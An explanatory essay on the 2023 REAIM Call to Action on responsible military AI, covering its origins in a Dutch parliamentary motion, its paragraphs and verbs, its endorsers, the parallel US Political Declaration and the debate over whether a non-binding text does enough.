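# The REAIM Call to Action: the 2023 Hague document on military AI

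## The 2023 summit and what the Call to Action says

The REAIM Call to Action is a legally non-binding international document on the military use of artificial intelligence (AI). It was issued at the end of the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands hosted in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023 with South Korea as co-host. The document has a short preamble and 25 numbered paragraphs. More than fifty states, including the United States and China, gave it their political endorsement.

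Governments that follow the "responsible AI" approach accept that armed forces will use AI, and they set principles for its development and use instead of banning it. Military AI includes weapons, but also intelligence analysis, surveillance and decision-support software, which analyses data and proposes options, such as targets, to a human who decides. Before 2023, governments had discussed military AI with one another mostly in connection with a single class of weapon.

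### The earlier talks on autonomous weapons

That class is lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. States have never agreed on a definition. The closest they have come is the wording in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which describes a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. That wording is provisional, because nothing is agreed until everything is agreed.

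The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of weapon. Governments began informal talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) in 2014 and handed them to the GGE in 2017, with a deliberately broad mandate to explore the issue and recommend options (Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*). The group's terms of reference require it to "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus" (GGE on LAWS, 2022), so in practice one objecting state can stop a decision.

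By 2019 this process had yielded 11 guiding principles, none of them binding. The group had listed ten "possible" principles in 2018. A year later it dropped that word and added an eleventh, on the interaction between humans and machines, and the treaty's parties adopted the list that November. The parties affirmed that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict and protects civilians, applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The delegations disagreed about much else. Some thought existing law was sufficient, while others wanted new law. They could not say how much human involvement a weapon needs, or at what stage. According to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, the US delegation insisted on removing "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from the group's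 2019 report.

When the Dutch government began planning its summit, the only standing forum on military AI was the UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons. The group was slow, and any member could block it. Its mandate covered only autonomous weapons, so it could not discuss most military uses of AI, such as software that ranks targets for a staff officer.

### From a parliamentary motion to a summit

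The summit goes back to an April 2019 debate about missiles in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament. The United States and Russia had announced that they would leave the INF Treaty, which banned their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. In *Motie van het lid Koopmans c.s*, Koopmans, Van Helvert and colleagues (2019) warned that technology was making new weapons cheaper and easier to build, and that some could kill enough people to count as weapons of mass destruction. They wanted the government to press, with like-minded countries, for a treaty or other binding rules on the production, placement, spread and use of such weapons. Their motion does not mention AI. The house adopted it on 14 May 2019, and Forum voor Democratie was the only party to vote against it (Tweede Kamer, *Stemmingen moties Bericht dat de VS en Rusland hebben aangekondigd het INF-verdrag*,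 2019).

Some accounts date the motion to 2021. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023), for instance, refers to a 2021 motion calling for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The confusion probably comes from a letter that Foreign Minister Knapen sent to parliament in October 2021, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2021). He announced that the government would carry out the 2019 motion by holding an international conference, and he narrowed the subject to AI. He also changed the goal from binding rules on new weapons of mass destruction, which parliament had asked for, to a concrete step towards international agreements on "normative frameworks" for military AI within existing international law. He called the conference a starting point and wanted countries outside the usual like-minded group to take part, because he thought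 an agreement becomes more effective as its support widens. He also stressed keeping the Netherlands' technological edge and a level playing field for Dutch companies.

His successor, Wopke Hoekstra, and the defence minister, Kajsa Ollongren, set the scope the following July. Their letter, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2022), defined the subject as AI in military operations, meaning the use of force and the preparations and decisions that lead up to it. They ruled out taking any decisions on autonomous weapons outside the CCW. By then they had begun closer talks with 17 countries about the conference's possible political outcome.

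According to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, the Netherlands presented a roadmap at the UN General Assembly in 2022 and held regional consultations with states and exchanges with industry. An expert workshop followed at a naval site in Amsterdam on 31 October and 1 November. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Expert workshop on responsible use of AI in military systems*, fifty specialists attended, and the speakers included staff from the Dutch army's robotics unit and the US Department of Defense's responsible-AI office. In January 2023 the Dutch ministers of foreign affairs and defence told parliament, in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2023), that they wanted the participating countries to agree on a final declaration.

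Alexander Hammelburg, a member of parliament, later asked the ministers why they had not sought a political commitment to ban fully autonomous weapons (Hammelburg, Hoekstra and Ollongren, 2023, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*). The ministers answered that they had chosen a broad and inclusive approach to raise the subject politically and so contribute to stronger regulation in time. They saw little support for negotiating a ban outside the CCW, and they doubted that a treaty without the major military powers would work. The organisers therefore chose a softer, less precise Call to Action so that more states, and more powerful ones, would take part.

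### Two days in The Hague

One of the summit's two tracks was a public conference at the World Forum for about 2,000 participants from more than 100 countries. They were officials, officers, companies, academics and campaigners. In a second letter that year, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2023), the ministers reported that the summit had included more than 45 break-out sessions, most of them run by outside organisations. The topics included autonomous weapons, drone swarms, bias, cyber defence, and AI in nuclear command and control. Between sessions the organisers showed a fictional film in which forces use AI for data analysis and surveillance, to give the panels a common case to discuss. Companies demonstrated products, and master's students played a simulation game. According to Just Security, speakers most often discussed how people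 and machines should work together and what meaningful human control requires. They spent less time than in earlier years on definitions and more on putting principles into practice.

The other track was a closed meeting of governments on the second day. Eighty states took part, many represented by ministers. The organisers had not invited Russia. Hoekstra presented the Call to Action at the end and also announced a Global Commission to advise on military AI. South Korea offered to host the next summit. The United States launched its own text, the Political Declaration, at the summit.

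The ministers told the Dutch House of Representatives that the Call to Action came out of a year and a half of consultations with a group of countries from every region, and that it also reflected their conversations with business, academics and civil society. This helps explain why almost every group can find a sentence in the text that addresses its concerns.

### Preamble and general recognitions

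The REAIM Call to Action opens with the benefits and risks of AI. It states that AI "offers great opportunities", including the processing of very large quantities of data and better decisions, then lists concerns about unreliable systems, the place of humans, unclear liability, unintended consequences and unintended escalation. The endorsers come closest to explaining "responsible" when they stress that military use of AI must comply fully with international law and must not weaken security, stability or accountability.

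The preamble also invites governments, industry, "knowledge institutions", international organisations and others to support the rest of the document, so its "we" is unusually loosely defined. Unlike a treaty, which binds its parties and has a specific addressee for each clause, the Call to Action could in principle be endorsed by a ministry, a university and an arms manufacturer alike, including the statements that only a state could carry out.

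Paragraphs 1 to 16 set out what the endorsers jointly recognize, starting with general points. They acknowledge that rapid adoption of AI may affect international stability (1) and see potential for AI to reduce harm to civilians (2). Although these governments are already buying the technology, they concede that they "do not and cannot fully comprehend and anticipate" its implications (3). They then call for better knowledge, including "myth busting" (4).

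### Humans, machines and responsibility

Paragraph 6 is the most important in the document. In it, the endorsers note that AI can shape decisions and say "we will work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions". The promise covers who answers for a decision, but not how much of the decision a human must make. A commander who approves a machine's recommendation after a glance remains legally responsible, so paragraph 6 is compatible with very different amounts of human involvement.

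The endorsers of the Hague text accepted weaker wording than the GGE's list in return for wider scope. In 2019 the CCW's parties affirmed that human responsibility for decisions on using weapons "must be retained", which is firmer than the Hague text's "work to ensure". But that principle covers only weapons. Paragraph 6 of the Hague text applies to any decision in which armed forces use AI, so it also covers the target-ranking software that lay outside the GGE's mandate.

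In paragraph 12, the endorsers reiterate the importance of "appropriate safeguards and human oversight" and add that one must bear in mind human limits of time and capacity. These limits matter because an officer's approval means little if a decision-support system produces proposals faster than the officer can examine them. But the endorsers don't say what should follow from this. A government could read the clause as a reason to slow the system down or to expect less of the overseer, and the word "appropriate" leaves that choice to each government.

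Paragraph 13 covers what the overseer needs to know. It says that military personnel who use AI "should sufficiently understand" its characteristics and the possible consequences of using it, including those caused by limitations such as biased data. The endorsers conclude that research, education and training are necessary, particularly on how users interact with AI systems and rely on them. The underlying worry is familiar from aviation and medicine, where people tend to stop checking a machine that is usually reliable. This recognition is the easiest to put into practice, since an armed force can include it in a training course.

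### Data, risk and the pace of adoption

Paragraph 10, the most technical, covers data. The endorsers affirm that those who handle data for AI systems should collect, use, share, archive and delete them consistently with international law and relevant national and regional rules. They also want adequate protection and quality controls from the early design phase onwards, including for training data. Early controls matter because later checks may not repair a fault in the data. For example, a system that learned to recognise vehicles from images of one region may misidentify vehicles in another, and its operators may find out only when they use it.

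The wording on risk is less detailed. In paragraph 7 the endorsers recognise "the need to assess the risks" of various applications, techniques and military contexts. The reference to context is sensible because the same image-recognition model poses one kind of risk when a mechanic uses it to inspect engines and another when an artillery unit uses it to find targets. Four years earlier, the CCW's parties had gone further, at least for weapons, by affirming that risk assessment and mitigation should be part of design, development, testing and deployment. The Call to Action doesn't list the stages at which risks should be assessed, although the endorsers do say in paragraph 11 that development, deployment and use all require close attention.

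Paragraph 8 reveals most about the document's outlook. In it, the endorsers warn that failure to adopt AI in time "may result in a military disadvantage", and that adoption without enough research, testing and assurance "may result in inadvertent harm". They propose a modest remedy, a greater exchange of lessons on reducing risk. An arms-control text would normally contain only the second kind of warning, but the pairing matches the Dutch government's plan for the conference. In July 2022 ministers told the Tweede Kamer that joint work by the foreign and defence ministries would keep the conference balanced between addressing the risks of military AI and recognising the need for it. Ollongren, quoted by the Government of the Netherlands on the closing day, called AI "of crucial importance to the armed forces of the future".

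### What the endorsers ask of others

Much of the rest is about sharing knowledge. In paragraph 15, the endorsers note that states differ in how they bring AI into their forces, and they call for exchange so that all states, "especially developing countries", can benefit from the opportunities and deal with the risks. This is the only mention of developing countries. In paragraph 18, the endorsers make the call for exchange somewhat more specific by inviting research, training courses and capacity-building.

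Paragraphs 17 to 25 appear under the heading "Our call to action". The most consequential request to governments, and one of the shortest, is in paragraph 19, where the endorsers invite states to develop "national frameworks, strategies and principles" on responsible military AI. They set no minimum content or deadline, so a two-page statement of values would meet the invitation as fully as a detailed directive with testing requirements.

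Two paragraphs of the Call to Action concern research, and neither commits funding. The endorsers support further study of the effects of rapid adoption, with an emphasis on human–machine teaming, in which people and AI systems share a task (21). They also invite academics and think tanks to propose methods and practical solutions (22).

Industry matters more here than in an ordinary disarmament text because AI is developed mainly in the civil domain, as the endorsers say in paragraph 17. In paragraph 23 they call on companies to support responsible military use of AI and encourage them to share good practices. They attach a qualification about national security and "restrictions on commercial proprietary information". Those two exceptions could cover most of what an outsider would want to know about a military AI product, such as its test results, error rates and training data sources.

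### How the verbs set the strength of each promise

In diplomatic texts, the verb determines how much a government commits to, so delegations fight over single words. At the CCW in November 2026, for example, a majority of states wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons, but Russia refused the word "negotiate". At about half past three in the morning, the delegates replaced it with "elaborate" (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). With that change and other concessions, the conference agreed to two more years of discussion, with no commitment to binding rules (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

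Read this way, the REAIM text has a clear gradient in the strength of its verbs. The table sorts the text's 25 paragraphs by their leading verb, except for paragraphs 6 and 17, which it lists under their strongest verb.

| Wording | Paragraphs | What an endorser takes on |
|---|---|---|
| acknowledge, recognise, realise | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8, 11, 13, 15 | Agreement with a description of the situation |
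| see a need, stress, affirm, reiterate | 4, 9, 10, 12, 16 | An opinion about what ought to happen |
| promote, welcome, support, encourage | 14, 20, 21, 24 | Goodwill towards exchanges, initiatives and research |
| invite, call on | 18, 19, 22, 23, 25 | A request, often addressed to someone else |
| will work to ensure, are committed to | 6, 17 | An effort of its own |

Only the two phrases in the last row come close to an undertaking, and both are weak. "We will work to ensure" promises effort, so a government that tries and fails has kept the promise. "We are committed to" is the firmest wording in the document, but in paragraph 17 it refers to "continuing the global dialogue" on responsible military AI. A few other phrases also suggest an undertaking but are weaker still, such as the statement in paragraph 11 that the endorsers "strive to continue to engage" with those who develop and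 use military AI.

In paragraph 19, the endorsers, which are mainly states, invite "states" to write national policies. Each endorsing government is in effect inviting itself as well as other governments, and it can choose not to write a policy without breaking its word.

### The day after

The Call to Action did not require governments that endorsed it on 16 February 2023 to change their plans for buying, testing or deploying military AI, withdraw any system, or file a report. Just Security called the text "relatively unspecific regarding concrete measures and prudent in terms of commitment", and its wording supports that description.

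Some endorsers had already done what the Call to Action invited states to do. The United States had published ethical principles for military AI in February 2020, and NATO members had agreed on principles of responsible use in 2021, so these governments could consider paragraph 19 satisfied by existing documents. A state with no policy had more to do, but it now had a reason to write one and an offer of other countries' experience to draw on. Any endorser that took paragraph 6 seriously also had to review the AI tools in its chain of decision, including those that only advise, and establish who is responsible for the result in each case.

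In June 2023 the Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer how it would act on the document. It would pay for regional workshops at which the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation, would train officials to train others in the uses, risks and law of military AI. It would also develop its own policy on algorithms, urge other countries to adopt national strategies, and keep working with governments that had attended the summit but not yet endorsed the text.

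## Which states endorsed it, and what they wanted

Fifty-seven states endorsed the Call to Action in February 2023. Just Security reported that number a month after the summit. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law, gives the same number and cites the Dutch government's list of endorsers, dated 21 February.

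Many press reports instead give the number of endorsing countries as "more than 60". *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI* (Sterling, 2023), a Reuters report that several outlets reprinted, used that figure. It probably came from the Dutch foreign minister, who said in *Speech by Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit closing event* (Hoekstra, 2023) that more than 60 countries had already endorsed the text. He may have included governments that had signalled support but then did not confirm it.

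The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) reported 58 signatories in October 2025. One more state may have joined later, since the Call is open to new endorsers, or the two counts may treat a territory differently. The Dutch list is titled "Endorsing Countries and Territories", and The Jewish Press (2023) named the Palestinian Authority among the endorsers.

### Who stayed off the list

Four of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council endorsed the Call: China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany, Japan, Australia and Singapore also endorsed it. Russia, the fifth permanent member, did not, although some online accounts wrongly list it as an endorser. The organisers had not invited Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine did not attend either.

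Russia was excluded from the REAIM process in 2023. At UN talks on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, Russian delegates called the process "destructive" and described it as an attempt by a narrow group of countries to impose ready-made solutions on others, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*.

Israel, India, Brazil and South Africa attended the summit but did not endorse the Call. Austria did not endorse it either. Courthouse News counted twenty attending countries that had not signed by the end of the summit. That fits the other figures, since 80 states joined the governmental meeting and 57 endorsed the Call, so at least 23 of those present did not. Some reports, such as TechSpot's, wrongly presented Israel as the only attendee that had not signed.

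### The hosts

At the ministers' meeting on the second day, Hoekstra (2023), in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit Ministerial Round Table*, compared the moment to 1995, when states banned blinding laser weapons before armies had deployed them. He thought military AI was also on the brink of full-scale deployment and that governments could still act in time. He used the laser precedent to argue for acting early rather than for a ban. AI is code that is by nature "neither good nor evil", he said, so the effort had to differ from traditional arms control. In his closing speech he called it "much more about risk management".

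After the summit, Dutch officials kept to the plan that ministers had given parliament in 2021. In an internal memo from April 2023, *Resultaten REAIM en afronding Motie Koopmans*, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs described the Call as a first step towards international agreements and hoped to take another concrete step at the next summit, in South Korea.

In the *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2023), the Dutch ministers of foreign affairs and defence told parliament that they still wanted a UN-agreed ban on autonomous weapons that armed forces cannot use in line with international law, and regulation of the rest. They saw no conflict between the Call and a future treaty because they still left formal decisions on such weapons to the GGE.

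South Korea's aims are harder to document. Its foreign minister, Park Jin, said at the summit that AI posed "new challenges that demand our attention", but this is too general to show what the government wanted. In May 2023 South Korea joined the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland and the United Kingdom in proposing to the GGE draft articles on autonomous weapons, based on existing humanitarian law and on conclusions the group had already accepted. That suggests a position close to Washington's. South Korea also offered to host the next summit, which gave the process a base outside Europe. The Dutch ministers expected this to draw in more countries from South Korea's region.

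### China

The evidence for China's aims in 2023 is thin. Sterling reported that Jian Tan, who represented China at the summit, urged governments to reject the pursuit of "absolute military advantage and hegemony through AI" and to work through the United Nations. The quoted remark sounds like a criticism of the United States, although it names no country.

The Call gave China little of what Jian asked for. It contains nothing against hegemony, and in paragraph 8 the endorsers even treat falling behind in AI as a danger. It also does not mention the United Nations. The closest it comes is an invitation in paragraph 16 to contribute to discussions "at the multilateral level".

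Jian's reported remarks do not explain why China endorsed the text anyway. One plausible inference is that endorsement committed China to very little, since it brought no legal duty and no reporting, while staying out would have left the subject to the United States and its allies. At the time, Just Security considered it uncertain whether China would help develop the idea of responsible AI or look for another way to regulate military AI.

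### States that wanted a treaty

On 23 and 24 February 2023, a week after the summit, Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica to discuss the social and humanitarian impact of autonomous weapons. In their communiqué, they called for a legally binding instrument to ban lethal autonomous weapon systems, in line with a proposal that Brazil, Chile and Mexico had made to the GGE in 2021. They took no explicit position on responsible AI, but Human Rights Watch described the communiqué as a stark contrast to the Dutch and American initiatives.

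Austria and Brazil, which did not endorse the Call, had wanted a treaty for years. In 2018 they and Chile asked the GGE for a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. By 2023 a clear majority of states in the group favoured one, but the consensus rule let a minority block it. Austria and Brazil may have feared that a non-binding text would give opponents of a treaty an alternative to point to. That would fit their record, but it is a guess. Just Security left open whether such states saw the Call as a step towards preventing autonomous weapons or as a risk to that goal. The Netherlands, however, wanted binding rules on some weapons and still supported the Call.

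There is even less evidence about the other countries' reasons. The Dutch ministers told parliament only that some countries had been unable to join so far because of "various considerations", and promised to keep involving them. Ynet reported that Israel feared a disadvantage against its enemies, but cited no named official or document. That explanation is incomplete, because the Call is not binding. The Jewish Press pointed instead to Israel's refusal to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israel may avoid even weak outside commitments on sensitive military technology, though that too is an inference.

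### The United States and its Political Declaration

The United States endorsed the Call and on the same day launched its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the summit that her government believed in "responsible speed", meaning that efforts to gain the benefits of AI had to be safe and follow the law of war. Reuters (2023) quoted her inviting "all states to join us in implementing international norms".

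American officials opposed a binding agreement on autonomous weapons and preferred statements about how existing law applies to them. They argued that military AI could do good. Mallory Stewart, an assistant secretary of state, said that better data analysis could help commanders avoid unintended engagements and reduce civilian casualties. Sterling attributed the reluctance of the United States and other powerful countries to accept legal limits to a fear of falling behind rivals. This is compatible with the American officials' argument, but they did not give it as a motive themselves.

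Much of the Declaration came from American domestic policy. The Department of Defense had adopted ethical principles in 2020 covering responsibility, equity, traceability, reliability and governability, and had updated its directive on autonomous weapons three weeks before the summit. With the Declaration, the State Department offered similar practices to other countries. Unlike the Call, the Declaration defined AI, as the ability of machines to do tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence. The table compares the Declaration's twelve guidelines with the closest passages in the Call.

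| Guideline for states in the Declaration, February 2023 | Nearest passage in the Call to Action |
|---|---|
| Take effective steps, such as legal reviews, to keep the use of military AI within international law | Full accordance with international law, with no method named (preamble) |
| Keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons | None |
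| Have senior officials oversee high-consequence applications, including weapons | Human oversight, at no particular rank (12) |
| Adopt, publish and implement principles for responsible military AI | An invitation to develop frameworks, strategies and principles (19) |
| Ensure that personnel exercise appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment | Humans remain responsible and accountable (6) |
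| Take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | Users should understand limitations such as biased data (13) |
| Use auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation | Data protection and quality controls (10) |
| Train those who use AI, and those who approve its use, to understand its limits | Understanding and training for those who use it (13) |
| Give each system explicit, well-defined uses and design it for them | None |
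| Test systems rigorously throughout their life, and monitor those that keep learning | A warning about adoption without enough testing (8) |
| Build systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that people can switch off | "Appropriate safeguards" (12) |
| Continue discussions, including on exports of military AI | Continued global dialogue, with no mention of exports (17) |

The Declaration is more specific than the Call mainly because it names steps an armed force can take. A procurement office could check whether a targeting system has a defined use, a test record and a way to shut it down. The Call offers no comparable checklist. But some of the American wording is still loose. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" lets each state decide the level, as does the Call's reference to "appropriate" oversight.

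*The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* calls the nuclear guideline the text's one significant innovation. The guideline was new for this kind of document, but the United States, the United Kingdom and France had already made the same commitment at a nuclear non-proliferation conference in 2022.

States that endorsed the Declaration would also promise to put the practices into effect, describe that commitment publicly, support similar efforts and promote the practices abroad. These promises were not legally binding either, but outsiders could at least compare a state's public description with its conduct.

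Jenkins called the American Declaration "the spirit of the summit coming to life", but the Declaration and the Call don't mention each other. Just Security concluded that they were parallel initiatives that could still reinforce each other.

### How the Declaration gained and lost momentum

The Declaration began as a purely American document, on which the United States sought comments from other governments. By October 2023 the United States had announced no other endorsers. On 1 November, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed it, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Later that month the South China Morning Post reported 45 countries, and *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) reported 47.

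These states endorsed a revised version with ten measures instead of twelve guidelines. The United States had dropped the nuclear guideline and moved the one on continued discussions to the general promises at the end. Most of the other guidelines remained, with some changes in wording.

The Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the REAIM summit, endorsed the Call to Action, as did the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Japan. Some endorsers were not usual American partners. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) mentions Libya and the Dominican Republic. According to the US Department of Defense, deputy defence secretary Kathleen Hicks said in October 2024 that almost 60 states, including the United States, had endorsed it.

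About as many states endorsed the Declaration as had endorsed the vaguer Call. Its more detailed wording did not prevent it from attracting a large group, although states had more time to join and the two groups were not identical. The most important difference was that China endorsed the Call but not the Declaration. It may have objected to the content, but it may equally have been unwilling to join a text that the United States had written and controlled.

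In July 2026, Just Security reported that the United States had suspended its work on the Declaration, despite considerable support among like-minded states. The other governments' endorsements remained in place, but the process had lost the government that led it.

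## The dispute over whether the text does enough

The Call to Action does not define AI or "responsible", and it does not mention weapons, nuclear arms or human rights. It does not name international humanitarian law either, although its preamble requires compliance with "international legal obligations" and paragraphs 10 and 17 refer to "international law". Paragraph 12 stresses human "oversight" of AI systems, a looser word than the "control" that campaigners for a treaty want. The document sets no deadline, reporting duty or review date.

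The Call's general wording on law gives officials little guidance, though it releases no government from a duty, because "international law" includes humanitarian and human rights law. Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, compared 13 international documents on AI, including the Call, and found that they do not consistently specify which treaties or principles apply. Such documents typically leave out Article 36 of a protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. Citing Article 36 in the Call would have pointed every endorser to a concrete procedure.

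The first complaints were about autonomous weapons. Safe Ground, an Australian campaign group, objected that the endorsers had not mentioned these weapons or any prohibitions on them, according to Gizmodo's *Australian rights group calls the summit a ‘missed opportunity’* (2023). The omission followed from Dutch policy, since the ministers had decided to leave formal decisions on such weapons to the CCW, but that policy does not explain the missing definitions or the lack of any follow-up.

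### The case for a soft text

The organisers had a modest purpose. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023), the participants wanted to put the responsible use of AI "higher on the political agenda". By that measure, the Call did fairly well. Just Security criticised its lack of concrete measures but still considered it politically significant that a large group of states had agreed to keep the subject on the international agenda. The summit had also taken the idea of responsible AI beyond the United States and NATO. Just Security thought this new agenda might in time lead to industry standards, national regulation and even binding instruments.

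Defenders also value the text's breadth, and events since 2023 have strengthened their argument. Stop Killer Robots itself drew attention to decision-support systems in *Will REAIM live up to its…aims?* (2024), including one that suggested human targets to Israeli forces in Gaza. According to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), US forces reportedly used Palantir's Maven Smart System with Anthropic's language model Claude to identify priority targets during the American-led air campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. A treaty on autonomous weapons may not cover such software if a person approves each strike, but the Call does. However, the United States had endorsed the Call, and nothing in the text would help anyone judge whether US targeting in Iran was responsible.

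Lauren Sanders, a researcher at the University of Queensland, offered another reason to prefer softer methods. She told Courthouse News that AI advances quickly while treaties are hard to update, and that technology with both civilian and military uses is difficult to regulate. The same report gave the example of a Japanese pastry-sorting system that developers adapted within a few years to identify cancer cells. This is a good argument against a treaty that lists particular technologies, but a weaker one against the treaty campaigners want, which would regulate what a weapon does, whatever software runs it.

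### The campaign for a treaty

Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition of non-governmental organisations that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch co-founded it, so the two groups' criticisms are not independent. The coalition's *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023) called both the Call and the American Declaration "vague and incoherent". The coalition also complained that governments had presented the two texts at the closing ceremony, which left participants no chance to discuss them properly. Stop Killer Robots (2026) added that the endorsers had not even advised that new legal safeguards were necessary.

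The Dutch ministers had deliberately made the text soft. The campaigners' more serious charge is that it does harm. In Human Rights Watch's *Statement to Convention on Conventional Weapons GGE Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Mary Wareham said the Dutch and American initiatives could encourage even greater investment in autonomous weapons. She argued that voluntary measures appeal to governments that oppose new law but want to look as though they are "doing something". Jessica Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht University, similarly told Courthouse News that the Call adds language that "further obscures a way toward a legally binding instrument".

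There is little sign so far that the Call drew states away from a treaty. A week after the summit, Latin American and Caribbean governments called for one. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (September 2026) counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations. The main obstacle to negotiations was the consensus rule, and Russia, which blocked a negotiating mandate in November 2026, had never taken part in REAIM. The Call may still have taken some diplomatic time away from the treaty effort. Just Security warned in July 2026 of "process fatigue", because states of every size already struggle to follow the many UN working groups.

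*Dueling Views on AI, Autonomous Weapons* (Klare, 2023) divides the wider debate between supporters of voluntary codes and supporters of binding law. The Netherlands wants both, and its main disagreement with the campaigners is over who must take part in a treaty. Wareham urged willing states to negotiate outside the CCW, which she said could take 15 months or less. States made the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions this way, without the United States, Russia or China. The Dutch ministers doubted that such a treaty would work for autonomous weapons.

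By 2026 Human Rights Watch had also objected that the abstract language of responsibility "risks erasing the obligations" states already have. "Erasing" is too strong, because the preamble demands full compliance with the law. But the clause in paragraph 12 on human limits of time and capacity could make the duty to verify targets less clear, because a government might cite it to defend hurried checks. Human Rights Watch argues that an army that chooses a fast AI-enabled method cannot then use lack of time as an excuse for failing to verify a target. The problem is a practical one, since in a 2025 exercise in Estonia British forces tested a prototype that its promoters said could cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes.

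### The trouble with "responsible"

Academic critics focused on the term "responsible AI". AutoNorms, a research project on how military AI affects international norms, set out its objections in *‘Responsible AI’ in the Military Domain*, published in Opinio Juris. Everyone at the summit agreed that armed forces should use AI responsibly, but not on what that meant. Each government could therefore supply its own definition and treat a national declaration as sufficient. Many officials also suggested that only some states' military AI is responsible, which made the word a way to distinguish friends from rivals. One speaker, Elke Schwarz, wanted the concept to cover situations in which armed forces should not use AI at all, but the Call identifies none.

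A defender of the Call could answer that binding law is often vague too. As Sweijs and Romansky note, the wording of international law often reflects the differing views of the states that agreed to it. Commanders must take "feasible" precautions, for instance, and what is feasible depends on the circumstances. But military manuals, court judgments and decades of practice have clarified such terms, and the Call creates no body or procedure that could clarify "responsible".

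The Call to Action could have been more precise without becoming binding. In *Inaugural Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, Teeratanabodee (2023) praised the effort but wanted concrete plans that others could track. For example, each participating country could have promised a national roadmap, and the second summit could have checked the progress made. She also thought the endorsers should have distinguished between kinds of military AI, since a logistics system and an autonomous weapon need different rules. The American Declaration, also non-binding, already named practical steps, although China did not join it.

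At the summit, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, asked whether armed forces will in fact use AI responsibly, a question that better drafting would not settle. If they will not, he said, governments need to consider binding international rules. According to Opinio Juris, armed forces will not use AI responsibly, at least in the near future. According to Just Security, Russell questioned whether the whole approach would inevitably fail to prevent ethically problematic uses. Governments also break treaties, so his doubt does not by itself prove that a ban would work. But other states can recognise a breach of a clear ban more easily than a failure to use AI responsibly.

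### Who shapes the rules

Russia's objection that a narrow group is imposing ready-made solutions through REAIM has some basis in how the organisers produced the text. Citing an interview with a diplomat, Natorski (2025) reports in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the Netherlands prepared and negotiated the text before the summit began. Just Security observed in 2023 that, judging by the session organisers and prominent speakers, Western states and their partners were largely leading discussion of the subject.

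The Call to Action creates no duties, and any state may join or ignore it, so "impose" is still the wrong word. The group that endorsed it included China, so it was not narrow. Russia's own proposal would also serve its interests. At the June 2026 talks, Russia suggested moving the discussion to the UN Disarmament Commission, which includes all UN members but works by consensus, so Russia could block any result.

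Companies are another possible source of undue influence. In paragraphs 16 and 23, the endorsers encourage their involvement. *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026), an essay from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), covers military AI diplomacy in general, including REAIM. It warns that such engagement can turn into undue influence over policies, norms and standards. SIPRI accepts that governments need industry's technical knowledge, because private firms dominate the development of the technology. Many states respond to the worry about capture by insisting that they alone will make the decisions.

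SIPRI does not think that is enough. Officials who lack the knowledge to question what companies tell them may have formal control without deciding independently. The Call's endorsers are exposed to this risk, since they admit in paragraph 3 that they cannot fully comprehend the implications of military AI.

Companies probably did not capture the Call itself. According to Teeratanabodee, neither industry nor civil society took part in drafting it, although the Dutch ministers had talked with both beforehand. The danger is greater in later work, where governments could end up judging companies by practices that the companies themselves describe as good. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2026), is preparing a framework of responsible industry behaviour and considers companies' participation critical to its usefulness. But not all companies want loose rules. At the 2023 summit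 Petter Bedoire, chief technology officer of the Swedish arms manufacturer Saab, asked governments for more guidance on accountability because humanitarian law is "not precise enough".

### Testing two paragraphs

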